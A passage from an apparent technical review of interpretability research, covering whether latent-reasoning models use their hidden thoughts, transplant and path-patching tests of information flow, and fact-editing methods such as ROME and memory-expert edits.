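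Zhang and colleagues' explanation doesn't separate these possibilities. They suggest that thoughts capture and amplify shortcuts, but also that the model doesn't depend on its thoughts. They could have tested whether the thoughts carry the shortcut by swapping thoughts between a prompt whose passage favours the right answer and one whose passage favours a wrong answer. If the answer changed to match the swapped thoughts, the thoughts would be carrying the shortcut. They report no such test on the models trained with shortcuts.

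It is also unclear whether latent reasoning made the model more likely to use the shortcut. After one pass through the training data, when the model still reasoned only in words, the passage accounted for about 20 per cent of the errors in the misleading condition. After the second pass, which introduced latent thoughts, it accounted for close to 100 per cent. But by then the model had also seen every shortcut twice. Separating these causes would require a model trained for just as long with written reasoning only.

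### Latent thoughts in chess

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write a five-part analysis of a chess position and then choose a move. He replaced the first two parts of the analysis with four latent thoughts and left the other three in words. He then used reinforcement learning to reward legal moves, with higher rewards for better ones. The share of legal moves rose from 48 to 61 per cent, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 to 0 on 100 test boards. The model still matched a chess engine's first choice only about 10 per cent of the time, so apart from following the rules more often, it apparently did not play better.

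Kshirsagar then changed all four thoughts together, before and after reinforcement learning. He repeated the later tests on 1,000 boards. The table gives the percentage of legal moves.

| Content of the four positions | Before, 100 boards | After, 100 boards | After, 1,000 boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One average vector for all boards | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
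| Random vectors of similar length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

(The 58 per cent differs from the earlier 61 because of small numerical variations between runs.)

Replacing the vectors at the four positions with zeros nearly eliminated legal moves, so those positions are connected to the later computation. But the model had never encountered zeros there, and the collapse may show only that the zeros disrupted the model. Using the average vector instead is more informative because it resembles a normal thought but contains nothing specific to the board. This replacement barely reduced legal moves.

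This is also the best evidence for Kshirsagar's claim that the improvement lies in the trained weights and not in what the model writes on its scratchpad. With the same average vector in place of its thoughts on every board, 48 per cent of the model's moves were legal before reinforcement learning and 58 per cent afterwards. The whole ten-point gain therefore appeared without board-specific thoughts. Showing that the weights had changed would not have been enough, because they would also have changed if the model had learned to use its thoughts better.

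The thoughts hardly varied across boards, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992 both before and after reinforcement learning. The Jacobian lens identified the next piece about 94 per cent of the time in written analysis but produced mostly incoherent words from the thoughts. Thoughts this similar could still carry useful information. If each one combined a shared vector of length 10 with a board-specific vector of length 1, perpendicular to the shared vector and to those of other boards, the cosine would still be 0.99. The replacement tests are stronger evidence because they removed any such board-specific part. Kshirsagar's discussion also mentions swapping in thoughts from another board, but he didn't run that test.

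The model wrote three parts of its analysis after the thoughts and could have done the necessary work there, which limits the conclusion. When Kshirsagar replaced a third part with thoughts, before reinforcement learning, legal moves fell to 19 per cent. He also suggests that latent reasoning improved the weights during training, but testing this would require repeating the training with meaningless vectors in place of the thoughts. The conclusion is also limited because each model comes from a single training run.

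Kshirsagar contrasts his result with one from Switch, a latent reasoning model for mathematics that Yang, Chen and colleagues developed in 2026. Replacing its thoughts with random vectors of the same length lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, and they concluded that the model needs the thoughts. But they tested only problems that the intact model had solved, so accuracy could only fall. Counted the same way, Kshirsagar's model switched to an illegal move on 33 of the 567 boards where it had made a legal one, or 5.8 per cent. The net loss was only 1.2 points because 21 illegal moves became legal. The two results therefore differ less than they first appear to.

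### Thoughts that carry an intermediate value

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found clearer evidence of useful thoughts in CODI. This method trains one model to solve problems both in writing and with thoughts, and it pushes the internal state just before the answer to be similar in both cases. They trained a three-layer transformer to calculate

s₂ = x₁·x₂ + 1, s₃ = s₂·x₃ + 1

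where each result is the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, s₂ is 5 and the answer, s₃, is 21.

A lens could read s₂ in all six thoughts. To test its influence, Liang and Pan changed x₂ and then transplanted internal values from the original run. Transplants restored the right answer up to 100 per cent of the time at the marker that opens the latent steps, about 80 per cent at the first thought and about 70 per cent at the second. They had no effect at the later thoughts, even though s₂ was readable there. But when Liang and Pan allowed the answer position to read only one of the thoughts or markers, any of the first four thoughts was enough to recover most of the accuracy. A transplant into the third or fourth thought may fail because the earlier ones still hold the wrong value.

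The last input, x₃, bypassed the thoughts. After Liang and Pan changed it, transplants at the thoughts restored no answers, but a transplant at the answer position restored all of them. The model therefore used its thoughts for only part of the calculation.

This pattern weakened on longer problems. With four or more steps, usually only the last intermediate value was readable. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, even that value was no longer readable, and accuracy fell sharply. They attribute the difference to how much information the model must retain. Multiplying 3, 8 or 13 by 10 gives the same remainder, 30, after division by 50, so the model no longer needs to store which of them it had. Of the 49 possible multipliers, the 29 that share a factor with 50 erase information in this way. No multiplier does so with a prime number, so every earlier step still affects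 the answer. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task without arithmetic, where they could directly control how many steps erased information.

Other evidence on CODI is mixed. According to Kshirsagar's summary, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai et al., 2026) also found that early thoughts have the greatest causal importance. But he reports that *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) re-examined an apparent alternation between storing and calculating in CODI's thoughts, and found the same pattern in comparison models without CODI's feedback loop or its training curriculum.

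### Why do the results disagree?

Whether a model needs its latent reasoning steps can depend on the task, even when the training method stays the same. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI models on three datasets and made them answer before they had finished their latent steps. The models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps on two sets of logic puzzles, but they needed at least some on arithmetic word problems. A lens could find a complete correct solution in 65 to 93 per cent of the word problems that the models answered correctly, counting numbers in the question as available. It found solutions to unrelated problems in only 2 to 8 per cent. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stress that this is only a correlation.

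A model can also depend on its latent thoughts without gaining accuracy from them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained more models on the same data to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent thoughts. The models that answered directly were as accurate as Coconut on the logic puzzles and within one percentage point of it on the arithmetic problems. Coconut's advantage over models trained only to answer directly therefore probably came from training on written solutions, which fits Kshirsagar's emphasis on the weights.

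Pretraining may make thoughts less necessary. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, used Coconut on four pretrained models and found that removing the thoughts lowered accuracy on logic puzzles by at most one percentage point. In GPT-2, the final answer already dominated the lens reading at the first thought. In a two-layer model trained from scratch on a simpler version of the task, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. Accuracy also fell in a 12-layer model of similar size to GPT-2, from 91.2 to 34.1 per cent, so greater capacity alone doesn't explain why the pretrained models could do without thoughts.

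But the models trained from scratch also had a different objective: to name the first point on the route to the answer after one thought, the second after two, and so on. This directly encouraged them to calculate intermediate values. The number of thoughts may also have indicated which point to name. If so, removing thoughts changed the instruction as well as the available information. Replacing the thoughts with the same number from another puzzle would separate these effects.

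Liang and Pan's results also suggest that learning the intermediate steps matters. On 31-step problems, the last intermediate values remained readable when Liang and Pan stopped matching the internal states of written and latent reasoning. When they also stopped training the model on written solutions, those values were no longer readable. Yet CODI models that had learned from written solutions still didn't need their latent thoughts for Dilgren and Wiegreffe's logic puzzles, so this kind of training isn't enough to make a model depend on them.

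Another likely factor is how much the model can get directly from the input, as in the earlier example of two competing signals. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that four kinds of models that reason about images also kept roughly the same accuracy when uninformative vectors replaced their latent thoughts. The paper proposes hiding the relevant part of the input image during training, but keeping it in the intermediate image from which the model learns its thoughts. This encourages the model to use the thoughts, much as switching off the side channel during training encourages CREAM to use its concepts.

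## How can a test show which path the answer took?

Swapping a model's latent thoughts can show whether the answer depends on them. But a changed answer alone doesn't show what the thoughts contributed. They may have carried a finished answer from an earlier component, or only information that a later component still had to process. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, separate these cases with a transplant that should produce a different answer for each possible path.

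### The football example

The experiment comes from research on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many specialised processes. He and Wu built a small language model, AFGW, whose modules communicate only through a shared workspace. One module stores who holds each object, another stores where each person is, and two more have no memory. The model goes through four rounds for each token of its answer. In each round, the modules look up records and write messages, and every module receives a weighted mixture of these messages in the next round. The readout depends on the final state and last memory lookup of one module, the receiver, and gets no direct input from the workspace.

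For the question "Where is the football?", the receiver is the module with information about locations, and the source is the module with information about who holds the football. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, the donor, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu ran the model on the original input but replaced the source's message with the one from the donor input.

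| What the receiver does | Answer after the transplant |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Room |
| Relays a finished answer from the message | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

The hybrid answer is "hospital", which is wrong for both inputs and follows only from combining the donor's facts about the football with the original facts about locations.

Accuracy can't distinguish relaying from combining, because both give "room" on the original input. Ablation can't either, because both fail without the message. A standard transplant also can't if the donor differs only in who holds the football, because Bill is in the hospital in both inputs, so "hospital" is both the donor's own answer and the hybrid answer. To avoid this overlap, He and Wu used only cases where the original, donor and hybrid answers all differed, and selected them from the facts in the inputs before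 seeing any output. Mazaheri's letter task applied the same principle by giving each prompt its own table of letters.

### Calibration and results

He and Wu first checked the test on small networks whose design determines where the answer is computed. In the relay design, the final stage receives only the source's message, so the source must compute the answer. In the other design, the source sends information about the person and the receiver looks up the location. They trained two networks of each kind and tested each on 1,024 cases. All four answered every question correctly but lost most of their accuracy when the channel was off. After the transplant, the relay networks gave the donor's answer every time and the others gave the hybrid answer every time. These networks are positive controls for two of the three possible outcomes.

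The four main AFGW models answered 98 per cent of the two-step questions correctly. Switching off the workspace lowered their accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points but barely affected questions that needed only one memory. When one message was transplanted, the models gave the hybrid answer in 97.2 per cent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without intervention. They gave the donor's answer in only 20 cases.

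The source had no direct access to the locations and so could not easily have computed the donor's answer, which makes this result less surprising. To address this, He and Wu trained eight more models in which either the source or the receiver could read both memories. These models also gave the hybrid answer in about 97 per cent of cases. When He and Wu changed one module's records during testing, about 98 per cent of the answers followed the receiver's memory and fewer than 1 per cent followed the source's copy.

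The ablation also overstated how much information the workspace supplied. With the workspace off, the main models answered 21 to 27 per cent of the two-step questions correctly, although the best possible guesses from the receiver's memory alone would have been right 46 to 53 per cent of the time. The models had become so dependent on the message that they made poor use of the information still in the receiver's memory.

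### Restoring and installing the queries

The message could affect the answer by changing the receiver's queries, the vectors that select records from its memory, or by entering the receiver's state directly. He and Wu tested which path it took by keeping the transplanted message but restoring the receiver's last queries to their original values. The original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, including 33 in which the transplant had changed nothing.

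The reverse test kept the original message and installed only the queries that the transplant had produced. It gave the same output as the full transplant in 2,047 cases. Among the 2,015 cases that the transplant had changed, both tests succeeded in 2,013.

Both tests are necessary. For example, suppose the score is b·q, where b is the message and q is the query, and the transplant changes both from 0 to 1. Restoring q to 0 returns the score from 1 to 0, but installing q alone leaves the score at 0, because the message has to change too. The restoration test by itself might therefore wrongly suggest that the query accounts for the whole effect.

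The queries' effect was also specific, since random changes of the same size left 93 to 97 per cent of the transplant's effect in place. In another test, a second donor gave the football to a third person, Cara. Installing only the queries from that transplant made the model name Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with two without intervention. The queries therefore determine whose record the receiver looks up.

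### Models that relay or ignore the message

He and Wu also trained two models with the same architecture, in which the source could read both memories. When training one model, they randomly changed the receiver's answer records in every two-step example, so only the source could work out the right answer. They left the records intact when training the other model and when testing both.

| Test on 512 inputs | Trained with random records | Trained with intact records |
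|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 512 | 510 |
| Correct answers with the workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Standard transplant: donor's answer | 512 | 512 |
| Three-answer transplant: donor's answer | 512 | 0 |
| Three-answer transplant: hybrid answer | 0 | 512 |

The first three tests give almost no sign that the models work differently. Only the three-answer transplant shows that one model relays the source's answer while the other combines the message with the receiver's memory.

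Randomising the receiver's records in only a quarter of the training examples was enough to make a model relay. Four more models that He and Wu trained this way gave the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. This fits the example with two weights, where a signal that is sometimes wrong loses influence to one that is always right.

The third outcome, an ignored message, occurred in two models with a different design, in which a single module read all the records and the readout had direct access to the workspace. Both models answered every question about a set of short stories, including two-step questions. Neither setting the message that the modules received to zero nor replacing it with the message from another question about the same story changed any of 2,048 outputs. The module that read the records could complete both steps by itself.

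Although the answer bypassed the connection from the workspace to the modules, the readout in these models still used the workspace. Setting the workspace to zero at the readout reduced the number of correct answers by 405. An experimenter therefore has to specify which connection an ablation removes.

### A second route around the workspace

In AFGW, the workspace is the only connection between modules, whereas a transformer always has other paths. For this reason, He and Wu added a direct connection between the two memory readers in two partly trained models. During further training, they set the workspace to zero in half of the examples, so the models had to be able to answer by either route.

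| Intervention | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers, of 512** | | |
| None | 364 | 363 |
| Zeros in the workspace | 342 | 357 |
| Workspace values from another input | 268 | 279 |
| Second-route values from another input | 240 | 304 |
| Both routes' values from another input | 109 | 124 |
| **Answers changed to the hybrid** | | |
| One transplanted workspace message | 76 | 134 |
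| Random change of the same size | 3 | 2 |
| Three transplanted workspace messages | 158 | 211 |
| Transplant through the second route | 171 | 123 |

The models lost only 22 and 6 correct answers when the workspace was set to zero, but 96 and 84 when it contained values from another input. The small loss from zeroing doesn't show that the workspace is nearly unnecessary, because the models had been trained to answer with exactly these zeros. The larger loss could still mean that the unfamiliar values merely disrupted the models. The hybrid answers are better evidence, because a random disturbance almost never produced them.

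Transplants through each route separately also show how much each route contributed to the effect. He and Wu calculate that the workspace accounted for 48% and the second route for 52% in one model, compared with 64% and 36% in the other. Restoring the receiver's queries shows where the receiver uses the information but not which route it took, because both routes affect the same memory lookup. Restoration undid transplants through the second route as well, in 419 of the 420 cases that those transplants had changed.

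In another pair of models, the second route started with weights of zero, and He and Wu never switched off the workspace during training. The second route stayed unused, with no measure of its use above 5 in 512. One would expect this if the workspace already supplied the answer and left little error for the second route to correct. However, the two pairs differed in both their starting weights and whether the workspace was always available, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

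He and Wu also applied the test to an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first named an object's owner and then used a table to find that person's locker code. Transplanting the internal state at the name raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. Removing the influence the name had through attention lowered the number of correct answers only from 100 to 69, so the model had another way to find the owner. The experimenters knew in advance which token carried the information and where the model would use it, but in most pretrained models researchers would first have to find both.

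### Path patching

Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests one connection at a time. An ordinary transplant changes a component's value for every later component, while path patching changes it for only one of them. To measure how component a affects the answer through a later component c, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on another input, x′, and save a's output.
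2. Run the model on the original input, x, and save every component's output.
3. Recalculate c's output on x, using a's value from x′ but leaving everything else that reaches c unchanged.
4. Run the model on x again with c's recalculated output, let the later components respond, and compare the answers.

The third step is easy in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum. If h is the stream that c normally receives, the experimenter gives c the value

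h − a(x) + a(x′)

Making the same replacement in the final stream, just before the readout, measures a's direct effect.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, use a small network that shows why separate paths matter. It has two inputs, a and b, and a third unit, c, that supplies their product:

c = a·b, d = a + b − c

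If a is −1 and b is 1, then c is −1 and the output d is 1. Setting a to zero also makes c zero, but d is still 1, so this ablation would suggest that a has no influence on the output.

Path patching with zero as the replacement value shows that a does affect d, along two paths. If only the direct connection from a to d receives the zero, c remains at −1 and d rises to 2, so the direct path had been lowering the output by 1. If only c receives the zero, d falls to 0, so the path through c had been raising the output by 1. The two effects cancel exactly, but they stop cancelling when b changes. With b at 3, for example, setting a to zero lowers d from 5 to 3. An ablation that changes nothing on one input may therefore have a large effect on another.

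### Path contribution and cancelling paths

Liu and colleagues developed a method that divides the whole output among all the paths that lead to it. It moves the input gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to its actual value. At each small step, it multiplies the slopes along a path by the change in the input, and then adds up the results. For the path through c, with t running from 0 to 1, this gives

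contribution of a → c → d = ∫ (∂d/∂c) · (∂c/∂a) · (da/dt) dt

Suppose the inputs move in a straight line from zero to a = −1 and b = 2, so that a = −t and b = 2t as t goes from 0 to 1. The slope of d with respect to c is −1, the slope of c with respect to a is 2t, and a changes at a rate of −1. The product of these is 2t, which integrates to 1, so a contributes 1 through c. The direct path from a to d contributes −1, so the total contribution of a is zero.

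| Path | Patching, b = 1 | Contribution, b = 1 | Patching, b = 2 | Contribution, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a → c → d | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b → c → d | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Actual output | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Path contributions always add up to the difference between the actual and baseline outputs. The patching effects don't add up to that difference here, because the product disappears when either a or b is missing. Patching therefore counts the whole product once for a and again for b, while path contribution assigns half to each. The two methods agree in a linear network.

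The table also shows that a's total contribution doesn't predict the result of ablating a. When b is 2, the contributions of a cancel, but setting a to zero lowers the output from 3 to 2. When b is 1, the total contribution of a is −0.5, but setting a to zero doesn't change the output. Path contribution describes how the output builds up from a baseline, so someone planning an edit still needs to test it.

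Liu and colleagues studied a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They found a unit in the first layer that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for that digit. The unit had 16,384 paths to the score, and strong positive effects along some of them nearly cancelled strong negative effects along others. Measuring only the unit's total contribution would have missed these effects. The researchers had searched for a unit that behaved this way, so the example doesn't show how common such cancellation is.

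The method can also measure how much of an output bypasses particular components. In an image transformer, Liu and colleagues divided the paths by whether they passed through attention heads in two chosen layers. For images of pill bottles, nearly all the output came through paths that skipped the heads in both layer 1 and layer 10, though these paths could still pass through heads in other layers. When the chosen layers were 1 and 5, the largest share went through a head in layer 5.

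### Choosing inputs on which the component should matter

Even a well-designed transplant is uninformative if the right answer doesn't depend on the component. Li (2026) illustrates this in *THEIA* with a test that uses three-valued logic (true, false and unknown). THEIA is a small network in which one module compares numbers, another checks whether a number belongs to a set, and a logic module combines their results. "True or unknown" is true because one true part is enough, but "false or unknown" is unknown.

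Li wanted to rule out a shortcut that lets the comparison result bypass the comparison module's output. For each test, he transplanted that module's output from an input with an unknown comparison into one with a true comparison.

| Original expression | Expression after the transplant | Answer if the model uses the transplant | Answer if a shortcut keeps the old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Unknown or false | Unknown | True |
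| True and true | Unknown and true | Unknown | True |
| True or true | Unknown or true | True | True |
| True and false | Unknown and false | False | False |

Only the first two rows can reveal a shortcut. In the last two, the other verdict already determines the answer, so the transplant should not change it even if the logic module uses the transplanted verdict correctly. Li therefore tested only cases like the first two. The answer changed from true to unknown in all 4,898 "or" cases and all 4,719 "and" cases, across five trained networks.

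These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem because, according to Li's equations, the logic module receives only the two verdicts and the word that connects them. The paired inputs differed only in the first verdict, so the transplant gave the logic module the same inputs as the unknown case. If the network answered that case correctly, it had to give the same answer after the transplant. Li acknowledges that the experiment is "tightly controlled by construction". The experiment confirms that the transplant works as intended, but the network had no shortcut around both modules to detect.

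Test inputs can also be poorly constructed. In earlier tests of the logic rules, Li made the comparison unknown by hiding a number that the set module also needed. This made both verdicts unknown, so the test measured the wrong rule. Hiding a number that only the comparison used solved the problem.

### A procedure for a boundary measurement

A boundary measurement should start with inputs where the component's content determines the right answer. Before running the model, the experimenter should write down the answers to expect if the model ignores the edit, relays it, or combines it with other information. An output that matches none of these predictions may mean that the edit simply damaged the computation.

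To confirm an edit, the experimenter reads the component again and checks that the running model uses the new value instead of a saved copy. Replacing the component's value with the same value should leave the output unchanged, as it did in all 2,048 of He and Wu's cases. If the output changes, the editing procedure itself affects the answer.

The test can then follow the change stage by stage, measuring what the component sends to other components, what those components retrieve or calculate, the final state before the readout, and the answer. In AFGW, for example, the transplant raised the weight on Bill's record in the receiver's last lookup from about 0.01 to between 0.52 and 0.63. If the message had changed but this weight had not, the change would have stopped between the message and the lookup.

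A measurable change at one stage may be in a direction that does not affect later components. The experimenter can test this by inserting the changed value from that stage into an unedited run, as He and Wu did with the queries. If the answer changes, the inserted value can affect the later stages.

**A test should include a positive control.** The best control uses the same component, edit operator and measurement in a model whose answer is known to depend on that component. Xun's library experiment had no such control. A negative control is also useful. He and Wu transplanted a message from the last round, which no module reads, and no output changed.

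To test the alternative path, the experimenter removes or changes the information on the suspected bypass and repeats the edit, a comparison similar to conditional co-ablation. If the edit now affects the answer, the component is connected. If it still has no effect, the component may not be connected. The second-route experiment shows why this test should use values from other inputs as well as zeros. Where possible, the test should also include a separate transplant through each route.

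A report should state the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect. Suppose an experimenter runs an unedited model twice on each of 100 inputs, and the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of 0.014. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.0014. With the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the experiment has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect 2.8 times the standard error, or about 0.004. If the edit in the positive control moves the score by 0.8, the smallest reliably detectable effect is about 0.5 per cent of that edit's effect.

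If repeated runs are identical, random edits of the same size are a better comparison, because they show how much the score moves when the edit has no relevant content. The experimenter should also report the average size of the changes regardless of direction, since positive and negative effects can cancel across inputs. When each answer either changes or stays the same, the number of cases limits how small a rate of change the test can detect. If none of 150 answers changes, the true rate could still be about 2 per cent.

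Another check is to weaken a connection that is known to work. In models similar to their main ones, He and Wu varied the weight of the source's message in the workspace during the transplant. At a weight of 0.97, the transplant had its full effect. At 0.3, it had 46 to 60 per cent of that effect, and at 0.01 only 1 to 3 per cent. Such a series could show the weakest connection that a boundary measurement can still distinguish from none.

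## When do edits to internal structure change the answer?

The best-known edits that change a language model's answers overwrite single facts. Meng and colleagues introduced one such method, ROME, in 2022. To choose a layer to edit, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that shows where a model carries a fact while it answers. Experiments have not supported the natural assumption that an edit works best in the layer where tracing finds the fact.

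### Causal tracing and ROME

Causal tracing compares three runs. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", lowers this to 0.001. The third run keeps the noise but restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLPs at one token position. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

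tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If the restored values raise the probability to 0.47, the effect is 0.469/0.922, or about 0.51.

ROME edits the output matrix W of one MLP. It treats the MLP's internal values at the end of the subject's name as a key, k, and the output Wk as the information stored under that key. Gradient descent finds an output v* that makes the new answer likely, and the edit makes the matrix return v* for k:

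W_new = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v*. The matrix C, an average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, limits the effect on other keys. Without C, the output for another key k′ would change by (k·k′)/(k·k) times the change for k, so a subject whose key overlapped with k by a fifth would receive a fifth of the edit. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) left C out of an edit to a 12-layer model and found that the edit promoted the new token about seventy times as far in places where the token did not belong.

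### Editing a fact where tracing does not find it

Hase and colleagues compared the two methods on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, already knew. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6, its usual layer in this model, and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. Yet tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 16 to 20. At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

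Scores this close to the maximum leave little variance for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent. The relationship between tracing and editing was strongest when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noised subject, the same situation as in tracing.

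Their proposed explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. Suppose layers 10 to 15 together give the old answer a lead of 4 logits over the new one. An edit at layer 6 or layer 20 that shifts the difference by 7 logits toward the new answer leaves it ahead by 3, even if the edited layer contributed nothing to the old answer. Makelov and colleagues' finding that ROME can work through a direction the unedited model does not use fits this explanation. Causal tracing may still correctly show where information about the fact travels, but it does not measure where an edit will succeed.

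Oskin's 2026 research helps explain why depth matters. It compared directions added to the residual stream of a 12-layer model with the changes that arrived at the readout. The cosine similarity was 0.11 for directions added before layer 2 and 0.33 to 0.81 for those added before layer 11. Early changes also spread more to other token positions. An early edit can still succeed, as ROME does in GPT-J, because later layers respond to it and ROME's search for v* accounts for their response.

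### Overwriting a Sudoku model's view of the board

ROME searches for whatever value produces the new answer. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, instead changed directions that had already been interpreted using probes. They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, with each token placing one digit in one cell. The model filled 98.4 per cent of cells correctly in new puzzles.

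Sudoku allows each digit only once in every row, column and three-by-three box. Linear probes recovered the board cell by cell with only about 80 per cent accuracy. But in the middle layers, 243 other probes detected with perfect accuracy whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box. The model therefore seems to organise the board by row, column and box rather than by individual cell.

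For the intervention, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards on which the model was about to place a digit. They transplanted values from the state after that placement, but only along the three probe directions for that digit in the cell's row, column and box:

x′ = x₁ + Σ [w_S · (x₂ − x₁)] w_S

Here x₁ is the state before the placement, x₂ is the state after it, and w_S is a probe direction of length 1. If the model was about to put a 9 in row 3, column 5, the edited state indicated that that row, column and box already contained a 9. The placement would then break the rules, so the model should choose a different placement.

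The top prediction changed in 99 per cent of cases. A comparison between layers shows that this alone is weak evidence that the model uses its representation of the board.

| Location of the edit | Fall in the placement's logit | Top prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Three earliest layers | 8.7 to 15.1 | 95 to 99% |
| Five later layers | 19.2 to 24.8 | 99 to nearly 100% |

The model had not yet formed its stable representation in the earliest layers, and probes trained there failed on later layers. Editing the earliest layers still changed almost every prediction. A changed top prediction is also weak evidence, because a board often permits several good placements and a modest disturbance can put another one first. The larger fall in the logit in later layers is better evidence. So is the finding that 73 to 76 per cent of the new top predictions were legal on the original board after edits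 at the two layers with the largest effect, since random damage would be unlikely to produce so many legal moves.

Kniazev and Fijalkow do not report a control for this edit that uses random directions or unrelated digits. The formula may also overshoot. If each of three directions needs a shift of 10 and every pair has a cosine of 0.2, adding the three shifts moves the state by 14 along each direction.

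Kniazev and Fijalkow's tests of individual components are more specific. They found 91 neurons in the last MLP that each respond when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell. On boards with two such cells, they replaced the output of one cell's neurons with an average. The logit for that cell's digit fell by 11.4, while the other cell's rose by 0.7. This is good evidence that the last MLP uses information about legal moves, but the evidence about the exact directions they edited is less certain.

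### An addressable memory and two-step questions

In the 12-layer model, Niu's edits to a shared memory carried over to two-step questions that depended on the edited facts. The experiment also included models that run the same three layers four times, so it can separate the effects of memory and repetition.

| Model | Two-step answers that followed the edit |
|---|---|
| 12 separate layers, no memory | 0 to 3% |
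| Repeated layers, no memory | 4 to 30% |
| 12 separate layers with memory | 71 to 96% |
| Repeated layers with memory | 78 to 92% |

The ranges cover five training runs of each model and count only edits that changed the direct answer. Every edit changed the direct answer in both kinds of model without memory, so failed edits do not explain their low scores. Suppose an edit changes Ann's sister from Beth to Carol. The model without memory then names Carol as the sister but still gives Beth's employer as the employer of Ann's sister. Niu describes this model's two-step answers as memorised. If so, it can answer the employer question without looking up the sister, which would explain why the edit does not change that answer.

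Niu examined the repeated-layer model with memory in more detail. Its memory consists of 128 experts, and a router selects two at a time. Switching off the memory reduced recall of single facts from 99.8 to 33 per cent. The backbone therefore appears to store about a third of the facts, although this estimate depends on the method of removal. Zeroing the experts' weights while leaving the router in place reduced recall to 2 per cent. A model with repeated layers and no memory reached 99.8 per cent recall, so the backbone could have learned the facts, but most of them were stored in the memory instead.

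Deleting some of the experts' weights reduced accuracy on new two-step questions more than recall of single facts. With a quarter of the weights deleted, recall was still 99.7 per cent, but two-step accuracy fell from 81 to 52 per cent. With half deleted, recall was 79 per cent and two-step accuracy was 2 per cent. A test of recall alone would have missed most of the damage from deleting a quarter of the weights.

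For every fact Niu tested, the main expert was the same whether the fact answered a direct question or supplied the second step of a longer one. Suppressing that expert reduced recall to 17 per cent on average, while suppressing other experts had almost no effect. An edit to this expert therefore changes what the model retrieves for both kinds of question.

For facts the model knew with confidence, editing a single row of one expert's weights changed every direct answer, and 98.9 per cent of the two-step answers changed accordingly. Only about 0.1 per cent of randomly chosen other answers changed. Among other facts that shared the expert, the edit changed about 5 per cent of the least similar and 50 per cent of the most similar. When Niu edited all 320 rows, the intended effects did not improve, but the share of changed facts in the same expert rose from between 6 and 30 per cent to between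 78 and 92 per cent.

These results come from artificial facts and small models. Niu edited different kinds of weights in models with and without memory, and searched less thoroughly for the best place to edit in the repeated-layer model without memory. That model's low score could therefore partly reflect a poor choice of where to edit. A coarser memory with 13 experts passed on 78 per cent of edits, compared with 86 per cent for 128 experts, so the result does not require a very finely divided memory.

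### Building units that are easier to read

Niu's 320-row edits would have looked as successful as the single-row edits to anyone who measured only the intended answers. Oskin made the balance between success and side effects the main measure in two papers on transformers with legible units, meaning units whose role a person can state. The first of these, Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, replaces the usual hidden units of an MLP with pairs of detectors:

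A = σ(W_a x), B = σ(W_b x)

σ maps each value into the range from 0 to 1. One unit then outputs A·B, which is high when both features are present, and another outputs A·(1 − B), which is high when only the first is present. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, the two outputs are 0.72 and 0.18.

A detector is easiest to read when it is close to 0 or 1, so training includes a penalty on v(1 − v), where v is the detector's value. With mean μ, the average penalty is

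average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

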